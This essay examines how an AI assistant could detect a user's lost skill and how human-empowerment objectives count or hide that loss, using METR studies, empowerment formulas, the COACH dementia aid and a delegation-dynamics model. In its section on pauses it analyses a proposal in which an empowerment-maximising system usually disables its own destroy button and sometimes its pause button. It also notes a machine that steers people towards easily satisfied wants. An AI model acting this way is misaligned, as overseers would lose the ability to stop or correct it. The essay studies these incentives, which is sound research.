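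Researchers who study programmers have already run into this problem. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found in early 2025 that AI tools made experienced open-source developers take 19% longer over their tasks (METR, 2026). In August 2025 it began a second experiment with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. The developers chose their own tasks and submitted them in advance, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. This design requires developers who are willing to do about half of their tasks without AI.

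More and more developers were unwilling to work without AI, and some declined to take part at all. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Some were less likely to finish a task after learning that they couldn't use AI for it, and one finished none of those tasks. Across more than 800 tasks, the estimated speed-up was 18% for returning developers and 4% for new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR concluded that these estimates were probably too low and were only very weak evidence of the size of the true speed-up.

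A blogger's reanalysis gives some reason to think that the missing tasks differed from the rest. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 12% on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. If developers can roughly tell where AI will help most, and hold back those tasks, the remaining data will understate AI's effect. The difference between the two figures is only suggestive, given how uncertain METR's overall estimates were.

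METR was measuring speed rather than skill. It attributes the missing data mainly to higher expectations of AI, but thinks that cutting the pay from $150 an hour to $50 also contributed. The developers' reluctance could reflect either lost ability or chosen delegation. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without, which sounds like avoiding extra effort rather than a lost skill. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, which could be a matter of taste, habit or fitness.

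METR can respond by paying more, running shorter experiments or assigning fixed tasks, and is considering all three. An assistant has less control and sees only the unaided work that Mara chooses to do or has to do during an outage.

### What behaviour can reveal about wants

The two Maras are a small example of a problem that computer scientists call inverse reinforcement learning. An observer watches what someone does and tries to infer their reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each situation. Most methods assume that the person chooses the best action, or at least chooses better actions more often than worse ones.

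In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can learn without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and includes the person's biases and mistakes. The person's policy, π, is what they would do in each situation. A planner and a reward function fit the person if p(R) = π.

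Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward is. Watching for longer does not help, because they already assume that the observer knows the entire policy.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the observer's problem, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. The person might want nothing and just happen to behave this way, or want to do exactly what they do, whatever it is, or want to avoid everything they do and be perfectly bad at getting what they want. Each of these takes little more than a description of the behaviour. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart that is about as simple and fits equally well, in which the person wants the opposite and always acts against what they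 want. Mara's logs, for example, fit "she likes delegating and acts on it" and "she hates delegating and always picks what she hates" equally well.

Anyone would reject the claim that Mara always picks what she hates, but they would be relying on what they already assume about people. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and argue that no amount of observation can replace them. Their case against relying on simplicity is less secure than their basic proof, which does not involve simplicity. How simple an explanation is depends on the language used to write it down, and their claim that sensible explanations are more complex than absurd ones is a conjecture supported by informal arguments.

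Mara's case is easier in one respect, since her assistant can safely assume that she wants her bugs fixed. But Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows how the environment works, including the chance that each action succeeds, whereas Mara's assistant doesn't know her success rate. It therefore has to separate three things: her effort cost, which is part of the reward function; any mistaken belief about her ability, which is part of the planner; and her actual ability, which is part of the environment.

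Other researchers have looked for assumptions that are plausible but still strong enough to be useful. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn a simulated person's planner from data. They assumed that the person plans the same way across similar tasks, and also either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong one, but it required an approximate neural-network planner, and the losses from that approximation outweighed the gains from learning.

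Knowing what someone wants can help us infer their beliefs from their choices. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed a server wants to win the game. With that assumption and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the researchers could infer what players believed about their chances from the direction of their serves. If we knew how much Mara minds the effort, we could infer her beliefs about her chances from her choices in the same way.

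Mara's assistant would still have to infer her ability from her beliefs. Economists often make this inference by assuming rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. It would be especially unsuitable for Mara's assistant because it rules out the possibility that she could have lost a skill without noticing.

### Models that allow for limited ability

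Most of this work treats what a person can do as known. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) examines what happens when the observer is wrong about it. In one example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger pack nearby. A robot that thinks the shopper considered both packs will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Likewise, an assistant that overestimates Mara's ability could conclude that she delegated the bug because she dislikes the work, when she may have preferred to fix it herself but been unable to.

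Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in small grid worlds. When the person would have made the same choice from their real options as from the ones the robot assumed they had, the errors did no harm on average, because mistakes in one direction cancelled out mistakes in the other. The worst errors came when the robot wrongly assumed the best option was available to the person and also missed options the person did have. The robot could then infer the opposite of the truth. This is a warning against overestimating what Mara can do, although the researchers fixed the set of options in advance and nothing the robot did could shrink it. In their model, an option is also either available or not, while Mara's skill is a matter of degree.

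*Getting to Know One Another* (Lee, Fong and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to her case. It presents a robot that infers a person's goal and capabilities together, where capability is the probability that an action succeeds. The robot estimates this probability as the share of observed attempts that succeeded. The method earned higher rewards in an experiment where 28 people worked with a robot on a shopping task and neither partner could pick up every item.

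The method relies on observing people attempt tasks, which delegation prevents. Lee and colleagues also assume that people know their own abilities and follow a fixed policy. The method's counts only accumulate, so old evidence never loses weight. Suppose Mara's assistant used these counts and had seen her fix 80 of 100 bugs before the year of delegation. If it saw no unaided attempts during the year, its estimate would stay at 0.80. If she then fixed 50 of 100 in the outage, the estimate would become 130 out of 200, or 0.65. If her ability had really fallen from 0.80 to 0.50, that estimate would be too low for her ability a year ago and too high for her ability now.

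### Models of people who change

Some researchers let the person change, but nearly always for the better. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied an observer who watches someone still learning what works. In one version, they assume only that the person's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero. The observer can then learn which action is best for the person, but not how much better it is than the others. That would be of little use to Mara's assistant, because delegating is the best action whether Mara is still able or has become rusty. In another version, the person chooses better actions more often and their estimates converge on the truth. The observer can then recover the values themselves, up to a fixed convention about their scale, but neither version covers someone who gets worse.

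*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) found that the way people's choices change as they learn can reveal what they prefer. Suppose someone chooses between two buttons that each deliver an apple or a banana at random. If the person never learns, their choices reveal nothing about which fruit they like. A learner tends to press a button again after getting the fruit they like and to switch after getting the other one, so their choices reveal their preference. Similar evidence might help explain why Mara delegates. If she delegated more after failing to fix a bug alone, doubts about her ability would seem to be part of the reason. If failure made no difference, tedium would look more likely. But the assistant would need to see her try and fail, and she rarely tries to fix bugs alone.

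Giles and Chan also tested observers in a simulated grid world with 25 possible reward functions, where a blind guess would be right 4% of the time. An observer who wrongly assumed that a learner's behaviour was fixed gave the true reward function a probability barely above 4%, even after 181 demonstrations. Observers who knew that the person was learning, but had some details of the process wrong, often did much better. A rough model of forgetting might likewise be better than none, though Giles and Chan tested only learning.

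In these two studies, the observer also has no effect on the person. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention an earlier exception by Chan and colleagues (2019), who modelled a robot that helps someone still learning which of several options gives the best reward. But that person acquires knowledge of the rewards, and the robot can't cause them to lose a skill.

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider a more intrusive observer, a machine that can leave a person alone or change their behaviour, for example through manipulative advertising. Several explanations fit what the person does afterwards. They may now want something new, or they may want what they always wanted but have been pushed into behaviour that serves it badly. Armstrong and Mindermann say that the machine has overridden the person's reward function when its action leads to behaviour that falls far short by that function.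 Whether Mara's year of delegation counts as an override would therefore depend on what the assistant assumes she originally wanted. They also show that a machine built to maximise a person's expected reward can do better by overriding, since it can steer the person towards wants that are easy to satisfy. Even in this model, the machine changes only what people do, not their chance of succeeding at any given action.

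None of these models allows a person's ability to fall because of the help they receive. One could easily reduce the success rates that Lee and colleagues use in every month without practice, but while Mara delegates nearly everything, the assistant can't tell from her logs how fast her rate should fall. If she lost 1% of her remaining success rate each month, it would fall from 0.80 to about 0.71 in a year, and if she lost 4%, it would fall to about 0.49. The assistant's estimate of her ability just before the outage would therefore mostly reflect the rate of decline that its designers had chosen.

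## How measures of empowerment count a lost skill

Suppose the assistant knew exactly that Mara's ability was 0.80 before the year of delegation and 0.50 after it. To preserve her empowerment, it would also need a measure that falls when she loses the skill. Researchers have proposed several measures besides the count of reachable states that Du and colleagues used, and these account for human ability in different ways. Mara's loss can leave some of them unchanged and can even raise one.

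### Influence over what happens next

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment as a formal measure in 2005. They borrowed the idea of channel capacity from the theory of communication, where it means the most information that a noisy line can reliably carry. In their measure, a person's actions are the input to the line and the later state of the world is the output:

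empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

Here A is the action, S′ is the later state, and I(A; S′) is their mutual information, the number of bits we learn about the state by knowing the action. The maximum is over p(a), the probability that the person chooses each action. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that how the world responds to each action stays fixed while p(a) varies.

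Empowerment measures what someone could do, whether or not they do it. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, use the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open, because it is good to be prepared. On this view, Mara's ability to debug alone has some value even in a month when she delegates every bug.

Channel capacity can register the loss of that ability. Suppose Mara can either leave a bug, which then stays broken, or try to fix it, which succeeds with probability *s*. The capacity is then log₂(1 + s(1 − s)^((1−s)/s)), which is 0.62 bits when *s* is 0.8 and 0.32 bits when *s* is 0.5. To reach 0.32 bits, she would have to attempt 40% of the bugs and leave the rest. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) point out in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*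 that this maximising behaviour is only a device for scoring the situation and does not predict what the person will do.

The figure fell because the example treats "try to fix it" as a single action that sometimes fails. If the designers treated each keystroke as an action, some sequence of keystrokes would fix almost any bug, and the maximum would include that sequence whether or not Mara knew it. Her capacity would be the same before and after the year. Channel capacity therefore falls when Mara loses a skill only if the designers include that skill in their description of how the world responds to her.

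*Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, which uses the true probability of each outcome, from subjective empowerment, which uses the probabilities the agent believes. If Mara has not noticed her decline, her objective empowerment is 0.32 bits per bug, but her subjective empowerment is still 0.62. An assistant with an out-of-date capability model would also calculate 0.62.

Channel capacity also fails to distinguish influence that people care about from influence that they don't. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an assistant maximising channel capacity can prefer an interface that gives someone broad control over irrelevant details to one that lets them attain every goal they might have. For example, an editor with thousands of colour schemes could score higher than one that helps Mara fix bugs.

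### Influence in practice

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) measures empowerment using the person's actual behaviour instead of the best possible behaviour. Its measure, effective empowerment, is the mutual information between the person's current action and a future state, given how the person and the assistant behave. It sums this over time, giving later moments less weight.

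This version is easier to estimate. The system learns to predict future states both with and without the person's current action as an input. If including the action improves the prediction a lot, the person has a lot of influence, and the assistant is rewarded for giving them that influence. The method outperformed Du and colleagues' method in harder versions of their block-moving task and in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, but every human partner was simulated.

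Myers and colleagues also prove a link between effective empowerment, E, and J, the average reward the person gets:

√E ≤ (β/e) J

The number e is about 2.718, and β describes how reliably the person chooses better actions over worse ones. The proof assumes that the person's choices follow a standard formula with this β, that the rewards they might care about are spread evenly over all possible states, that some combination of human and robot behaviour can reach every state, and that the measure extends far enough into the future. Under those conditions, high effective empowerment guarantees at least a certain average reward.

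The guarantee is weaker than it may sound. J is an average over everything the person might want, so it may be a poor guide to what Mara actually wants. J also counts only the reward she gets while the assistant is working with her. The theorem assumes β stays fixed, so it doesn't cover a person who gets worse at choosing because of the help.

Effective empowerment can even rise when someone loses a skill. Suppose Mara delegates 98% of her bugs, as in the simple model of delegation, and attempts the rest alone, and the future state is whether the bug gets fixed. When she can fix 80% alone and the assistant fixes 90%, her choice of whether to delegate has little effect on the outcome. The mutual information between choice and outcome is about 0.001 bits per bug. If her own rate falls to 50%, the choice has a larger effect, and the mutual information rises to about 0.014 bits. Both values are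 tiny, but an assistant trying to increase this measure would count the change as an improvement.

### The chance of attaining a goal

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham start from goals instead of influence, partly inspired by the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach. They published a first version of their measure in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and a revised one in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). For every goal a person might have, the system estimates C, the chance that the person would attain it if they tried. Later success counts for a little less, but the examples here ignore that. The person's power, in bits, is

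I = log₂ Σ C²

where the sum runs over all the goals. The system doesn't need to know which goal the person has. It does need a model of how the person would behave for each goal, including their habits and mistakes, so human ability enters the measure directly.

In the revised version, Heitzig and Potham derive most of the formula from conditions that they think a measure of power should meet. One condition is that every state of the world satisfies at least one possible goal, which keeps the value of I from falling below zero. Another is that reliable options are worth more than unreliable ones, which requires the exponent on C to be greater than 1. With an exponent of 2, someone who can secure either of two outcomes for certain has one bit of power, while someone who has only a 50% chance of achieving whichever of four outcomes they pursue has none.

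The conditions do not settle on 2 in particular. Heitzig and Potham choose it because it gives the measure a symmetrical range. If a person can bring about any of *k* outcomes for certain, I is log₂ *k*, and if chance alone picks one of the *k*, I is −log₂ *k*. (This argument leaves aside the goal that is already met.)

Suppose Mara has one goal that is already met and eight others, each of which depends on fixing a bug. Before the year of delegation, C is 0.8 for each of the eight when she works alone, so her power is log₂(1 + 8 × 0.64) = 2.61 bits. Afterwards her power is log₂(1 + 8 × 0.25) = 1.58 bits. She has lost about one bit, which is equivalent to losing the choice between two certain outcomes.

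| Situation | C for each of the eight goals | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, before the year | 0.80 | 2.61 |
| Alone, after the year | 0.50 | 1.58 |
| With the assistant, before or after | 0.90 | 2.90 |
| Assistant absent 5% of the time, before | 0.895 | 2.89 |
| Assistant absent 5% of the time, after | 0.88 | 2.85 |

The size of the loss depends on the designers' choices. With an exponent of 1 instead of 2, Mara would have lost 0.57 bits. If the list also included 91 goals that she was certain to attain either way, the loss would be only 0.05 bits, although her debugging would be the same. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the choice of goals can distort the measure, because some goals come in many more variations than others.

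Building human limits into the measure changes how many options an assistant offers. An assistant maximising channel capacity would offer a person as many options as possible. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, their system offers about (e^β − 1) options, where β again describes how reliably the person chooses well. It would offer about 19 options when β is 3 and 6 when β is 2. Offering fewer options may be considerate towards someone who really does choose less reliably. But if the assistant mistook Mara's delegation for a loss of ability, it would narrow her choices for no reason.

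### Why the assistant's presence hides the loss

The third row of the table shows the main problem. As long as Mara can hand a bug to the assistant, she has a 90% chance of getting it fixed, whatever her own skill. Her aided empowerment, measured with the assistant available, was therefore 2.90 bits both before and after the year. Her unaided empowerment, measured without it, fell by one bit.

Changing the formula would not solve this. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues treat the assistant's behaviour as part of the channel between a person's actions and the results, which in effect makes the assistant part of the person's surroundings, like electricity. Channel capacity therefore doesn't reflect the lost skill either. If Mara can leave a bug, try to fix it alone or delegate it, her capacity is 0.76 bits per bug whether she can fix 80% of bugs alone or 50%.

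The same thing would happen with a monitoring method that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose for systems in use. They estimate a lower limit on how much people's behaviour reveals about their goals, and suggest using it to track how much power users retain. The estimate requires only logged data on how often people attain the goals they pursue and how often they would attain them by chance. In Mara's logs, her bugs would get fixed about 90% of the time throughout the year.

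There is a case for treating Mara's aided empowerment as her real empowerment. Few people practice long division in case they lose access to calculators. If the assistant were always available and never got worse, losing the unaided skill might not matter for fixing bugs. But Mara's assistant has already had one outage, so the question is how much weight to give outages.

Suppose the assistant is absent 5% of the time. Mara's average chance of fixing a bug would be 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.895 before the year and 0.88 after it. If the system averages her chances with and without the assistant before calculating her power, her calculated power falls by only about 0.04 bits over the year.

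Mara's calculated loss is somewhat larger if the system treats outages as separate periods, because Heitzig and Potham's formula for long-term power gives extra weight to periods when people have little power. With the formula's parameters for aversion to inequality and uncertainty all set to 1, her loss would be about 0.09 bits, which is still less than a tenth of what she loses during the outage itself.

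Because the loss is so small, the assistant has little reason to help her practise. Suppose a year of practice would bring her back to 0.80, but explaining its fixes would leave the assistant less time to fix bugs. If the share of bugs fixed with its help fell from 90% to 88%, her average chance would be 0.95 × 0.88 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.876, slightly below the 0.88 she would have without practice. A system maximising this measure would therefore not teach her.

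### Assuming the system will fail

Heitzig and Potham recognise that their system might make people dependent on it, so they suggest designing it to plan for its own eventual failure. In an appendix to the 2026 paper, they add a constant chance, δ, that the system breaks down at each time step, temporarily or permanently, and then does nothing. They expect this to prevent plans that make people depend too much on the system's presence.

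They require δ, the assumed chance of a breakdown at each step, to be greater than 1 − γ, where γ is the factor by which the system discounts each further step into the future. They don't explain this threshold. If γ is 0.99, δ must be above 1%. If breakdowns are permanent, a δ of exactly 1% puts about half of the total weight on times after the system has failed, because the chance of a breakdown accumulates about as fast as the discounting.

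For Mara, this would turn a 5% absence into roughly a 50% absence. Her loss of skill would lower her measured empowerment by 0.46 bits instead of 0.04 if the chances are averaged first, and by 0.65 under the long-term formula. Teaching her would also become worthwhile unless it reduced the share of bugs fixed with the assistant's help from 90% to below 60%.

The length of the assumed breakdown therefore matters as much as its likelihood. If the system assumed the same 1% chance but expected every breakdown to last a single step, it would give its own absence only about 1% of the weight, and Mara's loss would almost vanish again. The remedy also requires the system to plan around a belief that may be false. If the real service is down 5% of the time, an assistant that plans for 50% could take up a lot of Mara's time with practice she would rarely need.

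Heitzig and Potham also propose a more pessimistic assumption, that the system may become permanently corrupt and start working against people's power. The calculation then reverses the sign of any power people have after the corruption, because the corrupted system would be trying to reduce it. A system that plans for this would have reason to leave people able to manage without it, and perhaps to resist it. Losing help is a milder problem than facing an opponent who knows your code, so assuming corruption could justify maintaining more skills than assuming a plain breakdown would.

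Neither assumption would help unless the system also had a model of how skills change. If it models Mara's success rate as fixed, then in that model none of its actions can affect her unaided power, however much weight it gives to its own absence. The framework allows for changing skills because it lets human behaviour depend on the current state of the world, which the system's past actions have influenced. A designer could include her recent practice in that state, but someone would have to estimate how quickly she forgets and relearns, and her logs contain little information about that.

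Both papers state the intuition that a system built on their measure would teach people useful skills, but neither reports a test of this. The 2025 paper has one experiment, in a small simulated grid where a locked door keeps a person from reaching the other side. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. This is evidence that the measure can produce useful help without information about the person's goal. But the person could not open the door and never learned to, so the robot had no opportunity to teach.

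One mechanism in the 2025 paper could lead to teaching. Heitzig and Potham allow β to differ between situations and note that the system would then have a reason to bring about situations in which people choose more reliably. It could do that by teaching people or by simplifying every decision for them. Which it preferred would depend on the resources each required and on how long it expected to be around.

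### When the system would allow a pause

The gap between aided and unaided power also affects whether people can switch the system off. In Proposition 10 of the 2026 paper, a person has power *y* while the system is active and a smaller amount, *x*, while it is paused or destroyed. The system decides whether its pause and destroy buttons work. A working pause button adds one bit to the person's power, because they can choose between pausing the system and leaving it on. But the system expects them to pause it with probability *p* at each step, and their power is lower by *y* − *x* while it is paused.

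Heitzig and Potham conclude that the system will usually disable the destroy button, since being destroyed would make the person's loss permanent. It will usually leave the pause button working unless the person is too likely to press either button or the gap *y* − *x* is too large. When *x* and *y* are both large, they give an approximate condition for leaving the pause button on:

pγ(y − x) < 1

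Roughly, the expected loss from a pause has to be less than the one bit the button is worth. In the simulation with *y* = 100 and *x* = 90, the system allowed pauses if *p* was below about 1/11.

The proof appears to contain a mistake that makes the system look more tolerant than it would be. It enters a power of *y* bits into the calculation as *y* raised to a negative power, whereas the paper's own formula for long-term power uses 2 raised to a negative multiple of *y*. Using that formula, with the parameters for aversion to inequality set to 1, the condition becomes

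pγ < 1/(2^(y−x) − 1)

With a gap of ten bits, *p* would have to be below about 1 in 1,000. With a gap of one bit or less, the system would always allow a pause. The qualitative conclusion is the same, but a large gap has a much stronger effect.

Atrophy would make such a system less likely to allow a pause, though this is an inference from Heitzig and Potham's proposition, and they don't discuss skill loss in connection with it. Atrophy lowers *x* while the assistant keeps *y* the same, so the gap widens. Before the year, Mara's gap is 2.90 − 2.61 = 0.29 bits, and the corrected condition allows a pause however likely she is to press the button. After the year, the gap is 1.32 bits, and if γ is close to 1, the system allows a pause only if *p* is below about 0.67. If she could no longer fix any of these bugs alone, the limit would be about 0.15.

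These figures come from a stylised example, and no assistant in use is known to make decisions this way. The example also treats *x* as fixed, which leaves out a benefit of pausing. Mara would practise while the assistant was paused, so an occasional pause could raise her unaided power and narrow the gap. A system that modelled the effect of practice might therefore be more likely to allow a pause than the proposition suggests.

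People may also become less willing to press the button. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that an organisation can have the legal authority and physical access to stop an AI system, yet find it hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. This would lower *p*, and the condition would then make the system more likely to leave the button on. The measure would still count the extra bit people get from having the button, even if they would find it very hard to do without the system. The paper recommends keeping human expertise and independent fallback systems, and testing the transition to them, which would make stopping the system less disruptive.

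### Training an assistant to write the predictable parts

Effective empowerment is the only one of these measures that has led to a coding assistant researchers tested with real programmers. Ellis, Myers and colleagues describe the training method, Empower, in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025). They reason that when a person types predictable code, their actions carry little information about what the program will become, so an assistant should write that code for them and stop when it reaches a real decision.

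The method starts from finished programs. It cuts each program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how likely the next stretch of code is, given what came before. It then picks the longest stretch that satisfies

−log₂ P(next stretch | code so far) < η

and trains the assistant to write that stretch. The threshold η controls how predictable the code must be. At η = 0.32, which Ellis and colleagues used with simulated programmers, the whole stretch must have a probability of at least about 80%. At η = 4, which they used with real ones, about 6% is enough.

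The connection to empowerment is approximate because the unpredictability of the person's next piece of code sets only an upper limit on how much information that piece can give about the future program, and a single sample gives a rough estimate of that limit. In place of human code, the training used another language model's attempted solutions to 4,138 programming problems, one for each problem.

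Eighteen people took part in the study with real programmers. Each spent 25 minutes alone on one of two Python problems, then 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant was trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to short suggestions. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which assistant was which.

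Fourteen of the 18 participants (78%) said they would enjoy using Empower more than the other assistant. The reported p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.03. Empower made fewer suggestions per person (208, against 333), and they were about half as long. Participants accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other assistant's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. More participants also rated Empower's suggestions as more relevant, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

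These results suggest that people like an assistant that stops before it makes decisions for them. They don't show whether Empower preserves skill, because the participants worked without help only at the start. Testing them alone again afterwards would have required a comparison group that had worked alone throughout and a new problem, since everyone had by then spent nearly an hour on the old one.

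Empower could affect skill in either direction. It leaves the less predictable parts to the person, and in the experiment by Shen and Tamkin, people who stayed mentally engaged learned more than those who delegated everything. But code that a language model can predict may still be good practice for a programmer. If Mara's bugs have standard fixes, an assistant trained this way might complete nearly all of them after she has typed the first few characters. Whether she gets rusty would depend on whether her skill lies in choosing the fix or in writing it out, which the training method does not measure.

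## Reading the drop as decline

If the assistant reads the drop as decline, it takes Mara's loss of ability as given and compensates for it, regardless of the cause. It might take over bugs she probably can't fix, or spell out steps she used to manage without prompting.

This reading is sometimes correct. Suppose Mara had suffered a head injury in the spring and never fully regained her concentration. Practice might not bring her back to 0.80, and an assistant that withheld help to make her practise would only leave her with broken code. The same goes for ageing and progressive illness. The reading is correct when something other than the assistant's help caused the loss and more practice would do little to reverse it.

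### A handwashing aid for people with dementia

Researchers in Canada and Scotland developed COACH, a device that guides people with dementia through washing their hands. A camera above the sink tracks the person's hands and towel, and software uses the images to estimate which step they have reached. The device can then wait, play a short or more detailed spoken prompt, add a video demonstration, or call a caregiver.

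*Automated Handwashing Assistance For Persons With Dementia Using Video* (Hoey, Poupart and colleagues, 2009) explains how the software chooses what to do. The software keeps probabilities for things it can't observe directly, including the person's level of dementia, whether they are currently aware of what they are doing, and how specific a prompt has to be before they act on it. For example, if someone's hands stay still for a long time, the software raises the probability that they have lost track of what they are doing.

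The designers gave the software a large reward for a completed wash and a penalty for every prompt. The penalty is larger for more specific prompts, because they make people feel less independent, and for any prompt given when the person is aware. Calling the caregiver carries a large penalty when the person is aware or responsive. The software therefore often does best by waiting, and detailed help is worth its penalty only when lighter help seems unlikely to work.

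Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues (2008), in *The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing*, tested the device with six residents of a care home, five with moderate dementia and one with severe. Each resident washed their hands once a day on weekdays for eight weeks. For the first two weeks, a caregiver helped as usual. For the next two, COACH gave the prompts and the caregiver waited outside unless the device called her or she saw a need to step in. The researchers then repeated both periods. The table shows how many of the five essential steps each resident completed, on average, without a human helper.

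| Resident | Caregiver, weeks 1–2 | COACH, weeks 3–4 | Caregiver, weeks 5–6 | COACH, weeks 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 73 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Woman, 92 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Man, 81 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Woman, 87 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Woman, 89 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Woman, 88 (severe dementia) | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Among the five residents with moderate dementia, the average number of independent steps rose from 4.4 with the caregiver to 4.9 with COACH, and the caregiver had to intervene 0.6 times per session instead of 1.7. The researchers counted a step as independent if no human helped with it, even when COACH had prompted it. The figures therefore measure what residents could do with the device, and are little evidence of what they could do without any help.

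Mihailidis and colleagues conclude that COACH supported people but did not teach them, because performance fell when the researchers withdrew it and recovered when they brought it back. Nobody did noticeably worse in the second caregiver period than in the first, which is mildly reassuring, but by then each resident had used COACH only about ten times. The researchers also suggest that people could start using it early in dementia without ill effects, but the evidence for this is thin because it comes from two residents who could already do nearly every step.

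The device didn't suit everyone. The 89-year-old regularly left out the soap and ignored the recorded prompts about it, although she responded when a person told her. The woman with severe dementia got worse during the study. In the last two weeks she needed the caregiver about 21 times per session, up from 14 at the start.

COACH's planning model builds in the decline reading by assuming that a person's level of dementia stays the same for the whole eight weeks, whatever the device does. In the model, prompts can change how aware someone is during a session, but they can't make the dementia worse. This simplification is sensible for a disease that damages the brain over years. In Mara's case, the same assumption would rule out skill atrophy caused by delegation before the assistant had looked at any evidence.

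### How compensation can cause further decline

Suppose the assistant responds to the outage by handling more of Mara's bugs. She gets less practice, and in the next outage she fixes 40%. The assistant lowers its estimate again and helps more. Each new score seems to confirm that she is declining, even if the extra help caused the decline.

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, work out where a loop of this kind leads. Their model follows a person's skill, θ, and the share of tasks the person delegates, p, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The AI has a fixed skill, θₐ. Two equations give the rates at which skill and delegation change:

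dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

In the first equation, (1 − p)(1 − θ) is what the person learns from the tasks they do themselves, and people with more room to improve learn faster. Δpθ is the skill they lose by delegating tasks, with Δ setting the strength of the decay. In the second equation, the squared terms measure how far the person and the AI each fall short of perfect work. If the person falls further short, the bracket is positive and delegation grows at a speed set by κ, but if the person does better, delegation shrinks. The factors θ(1 − θ) and p(1 − p) keep both quantities between 0 and 1.

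If a person always delegates the same fraction p of tasks, their skill settles at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp), whatever its starting value between 0 and 1. When Δ is 2, skill settles at 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54, for someone who delegates 30% of tasks, and at about 0.43 for someone who delegates 40%. Delegating slightly more lowers skill slightly, with no sudden drop.

Once delegation responds to results, the outcome depends on where the person starts. Suppose the AI's skill is 0.5 and Δ is still 2. At skill 0.5 and delegation 1/3, neither skill nor delegation changes, because the person is as good as the AI and has no reason to delegate more or less, and learning and decay cancel out. But this balance is unstable. Someone with skill 0.5 who delegates 30% of tasks learns slightly more than they forget, overtakes the AI, and delegates less and less until they have full skill and delegate nothing. If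 they delegate 40% instead, they fall below the AI, delegate more, and keep losing skill until they have none and delegate everything.

These are the only two stable end states in the model. A curve through the balance point separates the starting positions that lead to one from those that lead to the other. The curve rises with skill, so a more skilled person can delegate more without ending up in the low-skill state. Even modest delegation can lead a beginner there.

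A better AI makes the low-skill region larger. People delegate more whenever the AI does better than they do, and a better AI outperforms people at more skill levels, including many who would otherwise have kept practising until they overtook it. If the AI's skill is 0.9 instead of 0.5, the balance point moves to skill 0.9 and delegation of about 0.05. Because the curve never falls as skill rises, anyone with skill below 0.9 who starts out delegating more than about 5% of tasks ends up with no skill. The low-skill region also grows if people overestimate the AI's skill.

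In the model, the person decides how much to delegate. But an assistant that offers more help whenever its success rate is higher than the user's would be applying the same rule on the user's behalf. An assistant that treats the drop as decline is likely to do this, because a lower estimate of Mara's ability makes its help look more valuable.

There are good reasons not to treat the model as a forecast. Huang and Vishnoi say they intend it to show qualitative behaviour and have not calibrated it to people. They chose the equations partly for tractability. The skill scale is not a success rate, so the assistant can't simply enter Mara's 0.80 and 0.50. The two extreme end states also follow from strong assumptions. In the model, skill fades to zero under complete delegation, whereas the old typing experiments suggest that people keep something that speeds relearning. When Huang and Vishnoi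 let the model's people also learn from the AI's output, skill in the low-skill state settled above zero, but there were still two end states.

The model also assumes that anyone who keeps practising alone approaches perfect skill, and so overtakes any imperfect AI. Because of this, Huang and Vishnoi can prove that a person who starts out less skilled than the AI can do better with it at first, but eventually does worse than they would have done without it. If people's unaided skill levelled off below the AI's, those who delegated everything would keep producing better work than they would have without the AI, though they would still lose the ability to do the work alone.

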